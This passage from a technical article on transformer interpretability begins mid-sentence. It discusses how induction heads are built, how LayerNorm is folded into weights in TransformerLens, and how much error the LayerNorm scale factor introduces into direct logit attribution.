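[[−1, −2], [3, 4]]

has eigenvalues 1 and 2, both positive, yet its top-left entry means that the first token lowers its own logit. The test is therefore good evidence about a head as a whole and weak evidence about any particular word.

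Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, obtained similar results with its own two-layer attention-only models. Adam Scherlis describes them in a comment published alongside the paper by Olsson and colleagues. His team replaced the heads' attention scores with idealised versions and measured how much of the loss from removing each head this recovered. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99 per cent for the previous-token head. For the induction head, attending to exact matches, and otherwise to the first token, recovered about 65 per cent, and adding matches on two consecutive tokens raised this to about 75 per cent. K-composition with the previous-token head dominated the induction head's QK circuit, but Scherlis doesn't give the models' position scheme, so we can't tell from this result which algorithm predominates when both are available.

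### The correction to the composition diagram

After publication, Elhage and colleagues discovered a bug in the software that had calculated the composition scores. The eigenvalues of a product of two square matrices stay the same if the matrices swap places, and so does the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The software had applied the same shortcut to the Frobenius norm, where it isn't valid. For example, let

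A = [[0, 1], [0, 0]] and B = [[1, 0], [0, 0]]

Then AB is zero everywhere and has norm 0, but BA equals A and has norm 1.

The faulty calculation happened to measure how much a second-layer head builds its query from the directions that the first-layer head writes to. An induction head has to do this to match the current token against the preceding ones, so the diagram highlighted induction heads and hid most other composition.

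The corrected diagram no longer shows a model with a single connection between its layers. K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens. These two induction heads may be matching on more than one preceding token, like the ones in Redwood's models. The error affected only this diagram, so the eigenvalue results and the behaviour on random tokens are unchanged.

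The position scheme had already ruled out pointer arithmetic, so the lack of significant Q-composition in the original diagram could not show how models prefer to build induction heads. The diagram's scores were also wrong.

### Do these models form induction heads more easily?

One reason Nanda gives for including shortformer-style positions in TransformerLens is that models form induction heads more easily with them. He isn't entirely sure why, but he conjectures that standard positional embeddings give a model two ways to form an induction head, while shortformer-style positions give it only one. He offers no measurements with the remark.

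The conjecture would make sense if early training partly built both circuits and neither became useful quickly. Another explanation is possible. With standard embeddings, a previous-token head copies the preceding token's position along with its identity, and the induction head has to learn to ignore the position when it matches keys. Shortformer-style positions remove this copied position information as well as the alternative circuit.

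An experiment could separate the two explanations by putting position vectors in the residual stream but subtracting them from the inputs to the second-layer keys. A duplicate-token head could then copy a position, but nothing could match it, while the previous-token head would still copy unwanted position information. If induction heads formed as early as they do with shortformer-style positions, that would favour Nanda's conjecture.

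Olsson and colleagues did run a controlled experiment on the formation of induction heads, though they changed the keys and not the position scheme. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at position j with the one before it:

k_j → σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

Each head learns its own α, and σ(α), which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much of the previous token's key is mixed into the current one. In "Mrs Dursley saw Mrs", the key at "Dursley" now includes part of the key for the first "Mrs", so a single head can match the second "Mrs" to it. One-layer models with this change learned to use earlier text much better, which ordinary one-layer models don't, and two-layer models learned to do so sooner than usual. This is good evidence that getting the preceding token into the keys is a bottleneck. The results make it plausible that a position scheme could speed up or slow down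 the process, but they don't show that shortformer-style positions do.

A direct test would train models that differ only in their position scheme, and record when induction heads form and which algorithm they use. Comparisons from 2025 do part of this on other tasks. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) uses a synthetic task called Indirect Indexing, which requires the model to use something like a pointer. The solve rates below are from three training runs with different random seeds.

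| Position scheme | Solve rate (%) | Position vectors in the values? |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 11.2 ± 2.5 | no |
| Rotary on half the channels | 28.5 ± 6.1 | no |
| ALiBi on half the heads | 27.4 ± 10.8 | no |
| Learned absolute positions | about 10 at most | yes, if added in the standard way |
| Sinusoidal absolute positions | 1.9 ± 0.04 | yes, if added in the standard way |

Only the absolute schemes would let a head copy a position, yet they did no better than the rest. A model that can express pointer arithmetic evidently won't always learn it. However, the task isn't induction and the sequences had only 40 tokens, so the table isn't enough to determine how easily induction heads form.

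*Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) tests which heads matter on a synthetic task under different position schemes by removing heads one at a time. In an eight-layer rotary model, removing one particular first-layer head made accuracy collapse, while removing any head in the later layers made almost no difference. With ALiBi and relative positions, the positional work was spread over many heads. Absolute positions produced a mixture of important and unimportant heads in the early layers. The choice of scheme can change how a model distributes positional work even when the task stays the same, so induction circuits may also differ between schemes.

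Other studies of how induction heads form use simpler settings. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) trains a two-layer, attention-only model with one head per layer to predict an item's label from earlier item-label pairs. It describes the K-composition algorithm, in which the first layer moves each item to its label's position. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the theoretical studies of induction heads it reviewed all used one-hot position vectors or ALiBi and its variants instead of rotary positions.

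### Both algorithms in GPT-2

GPT-2 adds position vectors to the residual stream, so it could use either algorithm, and it behaves as though it has induction heads. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) gives the example of the prompt "N", which GPT-2 might continue with "athan" or "ancy". After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it gives "athan" a much higher probability. In another comment on the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Tom Lieberum identified candidate induction heads in GPT-2 models by their behaviour, most of them in the middle layers or later. In GPT-2 XL, one head attended from almost every token of a repeated paragraph to the token after that token's first occurrence.

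The evidence for K-composition comes from GPT-2 small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how the model finishes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". From the second "John", induction heads attend to the token after the first "John", and they depend on previous-token heads to do so. *Talking Heads* (2024) examines one such pair, in which a previous-token head in layer 4 supplies keys to an induction head in layer 5.

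There is less evidence for pointer arithmetic in GPT-2. Olsson and colleagues write that they have seen evidence of it, and describe a head that copies the position of an earlier match and an induction head that rotates that position one token forward. They name no heads and give no measurements, so readers can't tell how many of GPT-2's induction heads work this way or whether any rely on it entirely.

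The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has similar parts. Its duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and, on the researchers' account, write the first one's position into the residual stream. Other heads carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it enters the queries of the heads that output a name and turns their attention away from "John". So GPT-2 small seems to copy positional information and use it in later queries, as pointer arithmetic requires, but it uses the signal to avoid a position rather than to attend to the next one. The researchers regard their account of the signal's content as a hypothesis, and suspect that the signal gives the distance between the two names rather than a plain copy of a position vector.

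A LessWrong post, *how do induction heads actually work in transformers with …*, describes a capacity limit that might favour pointer arithmetic. Induction is supposed to work for any pair of tokens, but a head can carry only limited information. Heads in GPT-2 small have 64 dimensions for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the previous-token head has to compress a token's identity heavily before the induction head can match it. A duplicate-token head compares the two tokens directly and then has to move only a position, which may take just a few dimensions because GPT-2's position vectors lie close to a helix. The final copying of "Dursley", however, is equally lossy in both algorithms.

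### Rotary models and large models

*When Attention Goes Blind* (2026) describes rotary positions as the current default. Models that use them have to form induction heads through K-composition or another mechanism that doesn't copy position vectors.

K-composition needs a previous-token head, and rotary models have such heads. Cheng and colleagues examined Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct and found many heads that attend a fixed number of tokens back. In Qwen, some attend one or two tokens back and others more than 500. The pattern persisted when the researchers replaced normal prompts with random ones.

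They also worked out how these heads do it. Before rotation, the queries of such a head all point in nearly the same direction, whatever the token, and so do its keys. The words therefore hardly affect the score, which reduces to a sum of cosines of the distance between the two positions:

score(i, j) ≈ Σ_l A_l cos(θ_l (i − j) + φ_l)

Here θ_l is the speed at which the l-th pair of coordinates rotates, and A_l and φ_l are nearly constant for the head. The fast and medium rotations add up at one distance, which produces the peak. The cosines come from position vectors in the 2021 models, while in a rotary model they come from the rotation, provided that the query and key stay almost constant.

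This explains the previous-token half of the circuit. The induction head must instead match tokens at any distance, so the slowly rotating coordinates should suit it best. Cheng and colleagues cite an earlier study consistent with this, in which Gemma-7B used slow rotations for semantic information and fast ones for positional heads. The "Aunt Sally" result in Claude 3.5 Haiku, described in the previous section, is also what we would expect from K-composition, although Kamath and colleagues didn't trace the key-side feature to a previous-token head.

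Olsson and colleagues' survey is still the broadest across model sizes, covering 34 models, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Induction heads appeared abruptly in every model with more than one layer, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Elhage and colleagues had already reported that many induction heads in large models form through K-composition with a previous-token head.

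However, none of the 34 models adds position information to the residual stream, so none could use pointer arithmetic. The researchers trained each model once, and models that shared a dataset saw the same text in the same order. Because size varied about a thousandfold in the largest series, the survey is strong evidence that induction heads don't depend on a model being small, but it provides little evidence about whether they depend on its position scheme. Lieberum's results for GPT-2 provide some evidence on that question, but only about behaviour.

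### What "universal" covers

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token after an earlier copy of the current one and raises that token's logit. In "Mrs Dursley saw Mrs", a head using either K-composition or pointer arithmetic would attend from position 4 to position 2 and raise the logit for "Dursley", so it would get the same two scores with either algorithm.

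The researchers checked the attention score against the weights and found that it correlated well with the eigenvalue measure for K-composition. But they did this in small attention-only models, where K-composition was the only one of the two algorithms available, so a high score doesn't necessarily indicate K-composition in GPT-2. They couldn't reverse-engineer the induction heads at all in models with MLP layers.

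Heads that meet the definition can differ in what else they do. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that translates between English, French and German scored 0.85 for attending to the right place but only 0.20 for copying. Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers process its output further. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* distinguishes copying token by token from copying meaning, and a test on random tokens can detect only token-by-token copying.

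The standard induction algorithm doesn't fully explain the behavior of even a two-layer model. If "Mrs" has occurred twice, followed first by "Dursley" and later by "Potter", K-composition alone doesn't favor either name. *'Recency bias' in an induction head* reports a slight preference for the later one in a two-layer attention-only model. The preference doesn't seem to come from the positional embeddings or from any particular first-layer head.

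Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, could show which algorithm a given head uses. It replaces the signal along one chosen path with the signal from a different text and leaves the other paths unchanged. For example, a researcher could change only the previous-token head's contribution to the induction head's keys, using a text that begins with "Lord" instead of "Mrs". A head that relies on K-composition should then stop attending to "Dursley", while one that relies on pointer arithmetic should still attend to it. Changing only the duplicate-token head's contribution to the queries, using a text where the earlier "Mrs" is in another place, should have the reverse effect. A head that uses both algorithms would respond partly to each change.

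## Folding LayerNorm into the neighbouring weights

The composition scores in the 2021 work multiply one head's weights by another's, as though the second head read the first head's output unchanged. In GPT-2 and the Anthropic models, that output passes through a LayerNorm first. Folding moves all of LayerNorm into the surrounding weight matrices except the division by a scale factor, so multiplying those matrices gives the effect of one component on another up to that factor.

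### The four steps

LayerNorm does four things to a residual vector x with n coordinates:

1. Centre: c = x − mean(x)
2. Divide: z = c / std(x)
3. Multiply by learned weights: w ⊙ z
4. Add a learned bias: w ⊙ z + b_ln

Centring is linear because it multiplies x by a fixed matrix, which removes the direction in which all coordinates are equal and leaves the other n − 1 directions unchanged. Multiplying by w is also linear because it is multiplication by diag(w), the matrix with w on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The last step only adds a constant.

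That leaves the division. Doubling x doubles both c and std(x), so z stays the same, whereas a linear operation would double its output. (This ignores a tiny constant in the denominator that prevents division by zero.)

The first section gave the formula for folding the last two steps into the next operation, which multiplies by a matrix W and adds a bias b. With vectors written as rows, as in the code of TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, it reads

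(z diag(w) + b_ln) W + b = z W_eff + b_eff

with W_eff = diag(w) W and b_eff = b_ln W + b. Row k of W is simply multiplied by w_k.

All heads in an attention layer compute their queries, keys and values from the output of the same LayerNorm, so w has to be folded into W_Q, W_K and W_V for every head. In the QK circuit, this multiplies the entry in row k and column l by w_k w_l. The LayerNorm before the MLP layer folds into the MLP's input matrix, and the final LayerNorm folds into W_U.

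Some models have no bias to which b_ln can be added. GPT-Neo, an open model similar to GPT-3, has no biases on its attention queries, keys or values, so TransformerLens creates biases of zero and adds the LayerNorm contribution to them. A folded model can therefore have biases that the trained model lacked.

### A worked example

Let x = (4, 2, 0, 2), w = (1, 2, 0.5, 1) and b_ln = (0, 1, 0, 0), and let the LayerNorm output feed into one neuron with weights W = (1, 1, 0, 0) and bias b = 0. The mean of x is 2 and its standard deviation is √2, so z = (1.414, 0, −1.414, 0).

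| Step | Original weights | Folded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply z by w | (1.414, 0, −0.707, 0) | already in W_eff = (1, 2, 0, 0) |
| Add b_ln | (1.414, 1, −0.707, 0) | already in b_eff = 1 |
| Multiply by the neuron's weights | 1.414 + 1 = 2.414 | 1.414 + 0 = 1.414 |
| Add the neuron's bias | 2.414 | 2.414 |

### Removing the mean

The coordinates of z always sum to zero, so subtracting the same number from every weight of a neuron doesn't change its output. TransformerLens subtracts the mean of each neuron's weights, which makes their new mean zero. In the example, the mean of W_eff is 0.75, so the centred weights are (0.25, 1.25, −0.75, −0.75). Their dot product with z is 1.414 × 0.25 + 1.414 × 0.75 = 1.414, and adding the bias gives 2.414, as before.

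A researcher can also centre the weights that write to the residual stream. Every layer subtracts the stream's mean before reading it, so subtracting the mean from each vector added to the stream doesn't change what the layers compute. These vectors are the token embeddings, the position vectors, the outputs of attention heads and MLP layers, and the biases on those outputs. In the example, this replaces x with (2, 0, −2, 0), which gives the same z. GPT-2 small's residual stream then has mean zero and occupies a 767-dimensional subspace of its 768 dimensions.

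Centring the output matrix W_U has a different justification. The softmax ignores any number added equally to all logits, so (3, 1, 2) and (1, −1, 0) both give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. TransformerLens centres W_U by subtracting each row's average over the vocabulary, which makes the logits average zero. This isn't strictly an exact rewriting, because the logits change while the probabilities stay the same. Centring helps because a component that raises every logit equally can look important in the original logits, even though it has no effect on the prediction.

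Some models apply a soft cap, which squashes large logits with the tanh function, before the softmax. Centring W_U in these models would change the probabilities. With a cap of 10, logits of 20 and 10 become 9.64 and 7.62, which makes the first token about 7.6 times as likely as the second. If centring first shifted the logits to 5 and −5, the cap would give 4.62 and −4.62, and the first token would be about 10,000 times as likely. TransformerLens leaves W_U uncentred when a model has a soft cap.

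### What the folded weights make readable

Suppose an earlier head writes u = (1, −1, 0, 0) to the residual stream. With the example neuron's original weights, u · W = 1 − 1 = 0, so the head appears to have no effect on the neuron. But LayerNorm doubles the second coordinate before it reaches the neuron. The folded weights include this doubling and give u · W_eff = 1 − 2 = −1, and the centred weights also give −1. If the scale factor stays at √2, the head lowers the neuron's input by about 0.71.

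The same multiplication works along any path between two components. For example, multiplying the token embeddings by a first-layer neuron's folded input weights shows which current tokens excite it directly, again up to the scale factor. Without folding, a researcher has to insert the right w at every step, and the wrong one gives a plausible number with no error message.

Errors of this kind affect direct logit attribution, which measures how much a component's output, sent straight to the output layer, raises or lowers a token's logit. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends folded weights for it and warns that raw weights give wrong attributions. However, raw weights also give correct attributions if the researcher multiplies by the final w before applying W_U.

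### Measurements that depend on the version

Folding does not change the model's predictions, but it changes many of the numbers researchers calculate from the weights. In the example, the neuron's weight vector has length 1.41 originally, 2.24 after folding and 1.66 after centring. A second neuron with weights (1, −1, 0, 0) has a cosine similarity with the first of 0 before folding, −0.60 after folding and −0.62 after centring.

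Composition scores change as well. For a head that writes only u and a neuron that reads with one weight vector, the score from the previous section reduces to the absolute cosine similarity between the two vectors:

| Weights | Score between u and the neuron |
|---|---|
| Original | 0 |
| Folded | 0.32 |
| Folded and centred | 0.43 |

The folded and centred version is usually the better choice for these measurements. Multiplying w and b_ln by 10 and dividing every matrix applied to that LayerNorm's output by 10 doesn't change what the model computes, so the lengths measured from the unfolded matrices partly reflect an arbitrary split of scale between w and W. Folding removes this split. Centring removes a direction that adds to a vector's length without affecting any later layer.

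The weights inside each attention head are arbitrary in a similar way, since doubling W_V and halving W_O leaves the OV circuit unchanged. TransformerLens has an option, off by default, that chooses a standard form. It calculates the singular value decomposition W_V W_O = U S Vᵀ, where U and V have orthonormal columns and S is diagonal. The new W_V is U S and the new W_O is Vᵀ, so the attention-weighted average of the value vectors has the same length as the head's output. The option factors the QK circuit similarly, but gives W_Q and W_K each the square root of S. In a rotary model, refactoring W_Q and W_K this way would generally change the attention scores, because the rotation acts between the two matrices, on the coordinates that the option replaces.

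Activations can differ between versions too. Centring the writing weights reduces the length of the example's x from 4.90 to 2.83. The shorter length is more informative about what the next layer does, because LayerNorm divides by a number proportional to it.

Folding can also affect tools trained on the original model, such as probes, which are small classifiers that read a property from a model's internal vectors. A probe that reads the first coordinate of x gets 4 in the original model and 2 in the centred one. In general, the reading changes by the mean of x times the sum of the probe's weights, so only a probe whose weights sum to zero is unaffected. Sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream have the same problem. The mismatch is larger at the output of LayerNorm, because the original model produces w ⊙ z + b_ln and the folded model produces z.

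### When RMSNorm can replace LayerNorm exactly

Once the weights that write to the residual stream are centred, the stream's mean is always zero, so subtracting the mean in LayerNorm does nothing. The standard deviation of a vector with mean zero equals its root mean square, so the remaining operation is RMSNorm, and GPT-2 can run as an RMSNorm model with the same outputs.

Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, worked out when this replacement is exact in any neural network. Jiang and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that it works for transformers that normalise before each layer. The newer method starts at a LayerNorm and traces its input backwards:

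- At a linear layer, it centres the weights and stops.
- At a multiplication by a single number, which can't turn a zero mean into anything else, it continues further back.
- At a residual addition, it checks every branch, because the sum is certain to have mean zero only if each branch does.
- At most other operations, including ReLU, softmax and joining vectors end to end, the exact replacement fails unless the output already has mean zero.

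In the last case, a developer can add an explicit mean subtraction at that point, which is worthwhile if it makes several later LayerNorms replaceable.

Guo and colleagues found that they could replace every LayerNorm in GPT-2, BERT, Phi, BLOOM, OPT and the vision transformer ViT. On one A100 GPU, processing two 1,024-token texts at a time, this cut the language models' running time by about 2 to 12 per cent without changing their outputs.

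For interpretability, the equivalence matters more than the speed. GPT-2 is equivalent to an RMSNorm model whose residual stream has no component in the all-equal direction, so mean subtraction alone can't give a trained GPT-2 any mechanism that an RMSNorm model with suitable biases couldn't have. The reverse doesn't hold, because RMSNorm models can use the all-equal direction like any other, and removing it changes their outputs. In the example, RMSNorm divides x by √6 and gives 1.63 for the first coordinate, but 1.41 if x is centred first.

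The equivalence also doesn't establish what a model will learn if it is trained with RMSNorm from the start. Guo and colleagues trained plain multilayer perceptrons on the CIFAR-10 and MNIST image datasets and found that LayerNorm kept the length of the final layer's input within a narrower range than RMSNorm did. In a small translation model, ordinary RMSNorm lagged behind LayerNorm after the first 100 passes through the data. The models in these experiments are very different from large language models, but the results are a reason not to assume that training with RMSNorm produces the same circuits as training with LayerNorm.

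### Architectures that restrict folding

Researchers can still fold w in an RMSNorm model, and the fold is exact for a model like Llama, which applies RMSNorm before each layer. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, which is what justifies centring, and it usually has no b_ln to fold, so the advice in TransformerLens is to turn off both centring and bias folding.

According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.olmo module*, OLMo 1 uses LayerNorm with every entry of w fixed at 1 and every entry of b_ln fixed at 0. So there is nothing to fold, but centring still works.

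Later versions of OLMo normalise in a different place. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.olmo2 module*, OLMo 2 applies RMSNorm after each attention and MLP layer, before adding the result to the residual stream. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.olmo3 module* gives the same layout for OLMo 3 and 3.1, which differ from OLMo 2 only in limiting how far back some layers can attend.

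In these models, w can't be folded back into the layer's output matrix, because division by the root mean square comes between them. Suppose an attention layer outputs (3, 4) and w = (2, 1). The root mean square of the output is 3.54, so the layer should add (1.70, 1.13) to the stream. If w were folded into the output matrix, the layer would output (6, 4), with a root mean square of 5.10, and would add (1.18, 0.78), which is too small by a factor of 1.44. For an output of (4, 3), the factor is 1.71, so no constant can correct both.

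The weight w also cannot move forward into the matrices that read from the stream, because it scales only one of the vectors added to the stream. The older loader in TransformerLens therefore switches off both folding and centring of the writing weights for OLMo 2. But reading from the stream is easier in this design than in GPT-2, because nothing normalises the vector before an MLP layer, so the input to each MLP neuron is already an exact linear function of the stream.

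Several recent models, including OLMo 2 and 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and the Swiss model Apertus, also normalise their queries and keys. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package* documents this for Qwen3 and Apertus. In both, the ordinary RMSNorm before the attention layer still folds into W_Q and W_K. The normalisation after those matrices has its own learned weights, which can't fold back into them for the same reason as in OLMo 2. As in Gemma 3, the product of the folded W_Q and W_K is not enough to determine the attention score.

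| Model | Before each layer | Elsewhere in the layer | What a researcher can fold or centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | LayerNorm | none | w, b_ln and the mean |
| OLMo 1 | LayerNorm without learned weights | none | the mean |
| Llama | RMSNorm | none | w |
| Qwen3, Apertus | RMSNorm | RMSNorm on queries and keys | w before the layer only |
| OLMo 2, 3 and 3.1 | none | RMSNorm after the layer, and on queries and keys | nothing within the layer |

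Mixture-of-experts models replace each MLP layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. The older loader in TransformerLens skips folding for these models. This seems to be a limit of the software, since algebraically w could be folded into the router and the input matrix of every expert.

### Shortformer-style positions get in the way

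Shortformer-style positions, a simplification used in small models, interfere with LayerNorm folding. For models that have them, the older loader in TransformerLens turns off folding, centring of the writing weights and centring of W_U, and prints a warning for each.

Folding into W_Q and W_K fails if the model adds the position vector p after LayerNorm, because w applies to the token information but not to p. Folding would work if the model added p before LayerNorm, so the warning suggests that the library adds it afterwards.

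The centring function causes a related problem because it also subtracts the mean from the position vectors. When p is added after LayerNorm, no later step removes its mean before it reaches W_Q and W_K, so the subtraction would change the attention scores. Centring only the token embeddings and layer outputs would be safe. Centring W_U should also be safe algebraically, because it shifts every logit by the same amount, which leaves the softmax output unchanged.

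A researcher can therefore do part of the folding by hand. The values receive no position vector, so W_V can absorb w and b_ln in the normal way, and W_U can absorb the final LayerNorm. The model's logit tables are then as easy to read as GPT-2's, but the researcher must treat tokens and positions separately in the queries and keys.

### Tied embeddings

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its token embeddings and, transposed, for W_U. Folding the final LayerNorm's w into W_U requires changing W_U but not the embeddings. Centring makes the two differ further, because it subtracts each token vector's own mean from that vector in the embeddings, but subtracts the average token vector from every token's vector in W_U. Applying the W_U centring to the shared matrix would alter the model's input as well as its output.

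TransformerLens therefore copies the shared matrix before processing it. For GPT-2 small, this adds about 39 million stored numbers. After processing, the two matrices differ, even though the original model had only one. OLMo 2 avoids this issue because its standard Hugging Face configuration keeps the two matrices separate.

### Rounding and further training

Folding is mathematically exact, but computers round the results. Many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which values between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart. If w_k is 1.5 and a weight is 1 + 1/128, their product falls halfway between two available values, and rounding changes it by about a quarter of a per cent. The original model also makes rounding errors, because it rounds the output of LayerNorm, but they differ from the folded model's.

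For this reason, TransformerLens converts weights to 32-bit precision before processing them. When the model-compression tool in the vLLM documentation centres embeddings, it likewise calculates the result in a chosen precision and then converts it back to the original format.

Small errors can matter more in mixture-of-experts models, because they may change which expert the router chooses. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a test of one such model, Mixtral, in half precision. The errors in its logits, relative to the standard implementation, had a standard deviation of about 0.002. These errors are small on average, but can be much larger for a token that goes to a different expert. *Special Cases* suggests leaving the weights unprocessed or using higher precision.

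Training a model further after folding is a more serious change, because gradient descent updates the folded weights differently. Suppose a LayerNorm weight is 2 and the matrix weight it multiplies is 3, so their product is 6. If the gradient of the loss with respect to the product is 1 and the learning rate is 0.01, one step of plain gradient descent changes the two weights to 1.97 and 2.98, and their product falls to about 5.87. In the folded model, the same step changes the single weight from 6 to 5.99. The two models gave the same outputs before the step but no longer do, so it is safer to finish training before folding.

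Guo and colleagues preserve centring during training by keeping the uncentred matrix trainable and calculating the centred matrix from it at every step. In theory, this is equivalent to training with LayerNorm. Dropout, a common training method that sets random coordinates to zero, breaks the equivalence because a centred vector such as (2, 0, −2, 0) can become (0, 0, −2, 0), whose mean is no longer zero.

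They tested their method on a 350-million-parameter GPT-3-style model, which they trained on WikiText-103 and then fine-tuned to follow instructions. The test loss was 0.243 with their method, 0.255 with LayerNorm, and 0.253 when they centred the weights once and then fine-tuned with ordinary RMSNorm. They don't report how much the loss varied between runs, so there is no clear evidence that conversion helped, only that it did no obvious harm.

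### Raw weights by default in TransformerLens 3.0

The GPT-2 parameter list described in the first section, with no LayerNorm weights and an added logit bias, comes from HookedTransformer, an older loading function in TransformerLens. Larson (2026) announced its replacement, TransformerBridge, in *TransformerLens 3.0* on 17 April 2026. TransformerBridge keeps a model's original weights unless the researcher asks for processing. According to the library's migration guide, this is the biggest change in behaviour.

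The redesign was meant to reduce the work of supporting new models. HookedTransformer needed its own implementation of every architecture, and any difference from the Hugging Face version could cause errors. TransformerBridge runs the Hugging Face version itself and gives researchers a common way to inspect it. According to Larson, TransformerBridge supported 48 architectures at release.

Researchers who want the old behaviour call enable_compatibility_mode after loading the model. By default, this function folds LayerNorm, centres the writing weights and W_U, and moves the value biases into the attention layer's output bias. Another setting restores only the old names for internal activations and leaves the weights unchanged. TransformerLens warns that the function changes the weights in place, so researchers have to reload the model to get the originals back.

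Existing code that loads models through HookedTransformer still gets folded weights, and Larson intends to keep that function throughout the 3.x versions. Code that switches to the new loader without calling the compatibility function will run normally but can produce different composition scores and attributions. If a replication fails after such a switch, the cause may be the unfolded weights rather than the model or the original finding.

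TransformerLens also warns that logits in compatibility mode won't match those from Hugging Face. For GPT-2, most of the difference should come from centring W_U, which shifts every logit at a position by the same amount. Comparing log probabilities removes this shift, so any remaining difference beyond rounding indicates an error in the processing.

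## The LayerNorm scale factor that cannot be folded away

After folding and centring, only LayerNorm's division by the scale factor remains. Doubling the residual vector also doubles the scale factor, so the result doesn't change. Because the scale factor depends on the whole vector, each component's contribution also depends on all the others.

Suppose two components, a and b, write to a residual stream with four coordinates:

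a = (4, −4, 4, −4), b = (3, 3, −3, −3), x = a + b = (7, −1, 1, −7)

The standard deviation is 4 for a, 3 for b and 5 for x. With both components present, the next layer receives b as b/5. If a researcher removes a, the layer receives b as b/3, so the contribution of b grows by two-thirds although b itself hasn't changed.

The same thing happens to logits. Suppose the output weights for the token "Dursley" have a dot product of 10 with a and 6 with b. The logit is then (10 + 6)/5 = 3.2, of which a supplies 2 and b supplies 1.2. Without a, the logit is 6/3 = 2. Removing a therefore lowers the logit by only 1.2, even though a supplied 2.

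### Holding the scale factor fixed

The usual workaround is to run the model on a text, record the scale factor at every position and every LayerNorm, and treat these numbers as constants. This makes LayerNorm linear, so direct logit attribution can divide the logit exactly among the components. In the example, it attributes 2 to a and 1.2 to b. These values are correct for this run, but they only approximate the effect of removing or changing a component, because the scale factor would then change too.

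The main argument for the workaround is that the scale factor is one number, so it scales every direction equally. At the final LayerNorm, it divides every component's contribution by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which component contributes most to a logit or, biases aside, which token has the highest logit. Most components are also a small part of the vector. If a component at right angles to the rest accounts for 1 per cent of the squared length, removing it increases the other contributions by 0.5 per cent. In the example, a accounts for 64 per cent, which is why the effect is so large.

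Elhage and colleagues point out a limit that applies even when nothing is removed. All paths through the same LayerNorm at the same position share a scale factor, but paths through different layers don't. If the scale factor is 2 before some layer and 5 before the unembedding, a path through that layer is divided by 10, while the direct path is divided by 5. So one can't tell from the weights alone which path matters more, which makes it difficult to compare pairs of heads from different layers.

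The scale factor also complicates attention scores. Ignoring biases, the score between query position i and key position j is divided by the scale factors at both positions. The factor at i is the same for every key, so it can make attention more or less concentrated without changing the order of the scores. The factor at j differs from key to key, so it can change which token gets the highest score.

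The problem doesn't arise at the first attention layer of small models that add position information only to queries and keys. The residual stream entering that layer contains only token embeddings, so a researcher can apply LayerNorm to each embedding in advance and then ignore that LayerNorm. Elhage and colleagues did this for their one-layer models. In GPT-2, the first scale factor also depends on the position vector, so one normalised vector per vocabulary entry isn't enough.

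### How large the error is

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error in direct logit attribution for every attention head in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They compared each head's attribution with the true change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream and recalculated the scale factor. The average gap was 49 per cent of the average true effect (95 per cent confidence interval: 30 to 66 per cent).

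This seems too large for heads that each make up a small part of the stream. A formula that Rushing and Nanda (2024) derive in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* helps to explain it. If S is the scale factor before the change and S′ the one after it, the logit changes by

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's own contribution, measured with the original scale factor. In the example above, this gives 0.667 × 3.2 − 1.667 × 2 = −1.2, as before.

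The first term multiplies the entire logit, so a small change in scale can matter. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10, and removing it gives S/S′ = 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so a 2 per cent change in scale offsets nearly 40 per cent of the head's contribution.

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. When they remove a component, the output changes less than the component's direct contribution would suggest. Later heads and neurons can cause this by changing their own outputs, and Rushing and Nanda showed that the final LayerNorm can cause it too. They found self-repair in Pythia-160M, a small open model, even when they removed a head in the last layer. The attention and MLP layers at each depth of this model read the same input, so only the final LayerNorm could respond to the removal.

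The size of the effect depends on what replaces the head's output. The researchers tested one last-layer head on the 2 per cent of tokens where it contributed most to the correct logit. The scale factor fell on all of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with zeros, on 98.75 per cent when they used its average, and on 90.66 per cent when they used its output on unrelated text. They suggest that a head's output often points in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it shortens the residual stream vector, and an unrelated replacement rarely lengthens it again. The 49 per cent error in GPT-2 small comes from subtracting the whole output, so it may overstate the error for the other two replacements.

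Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across several models, the scale factor compensates for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. They divided the compensation by the direct effect at each token and limited the result to between 0 and 100 per cent. The lower limit raises the average by turning negative values into zeros. They describe the figure as an indication that the compensation exists rather than a precise measurement. Their introduction also gives 30 per cent as a possible share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

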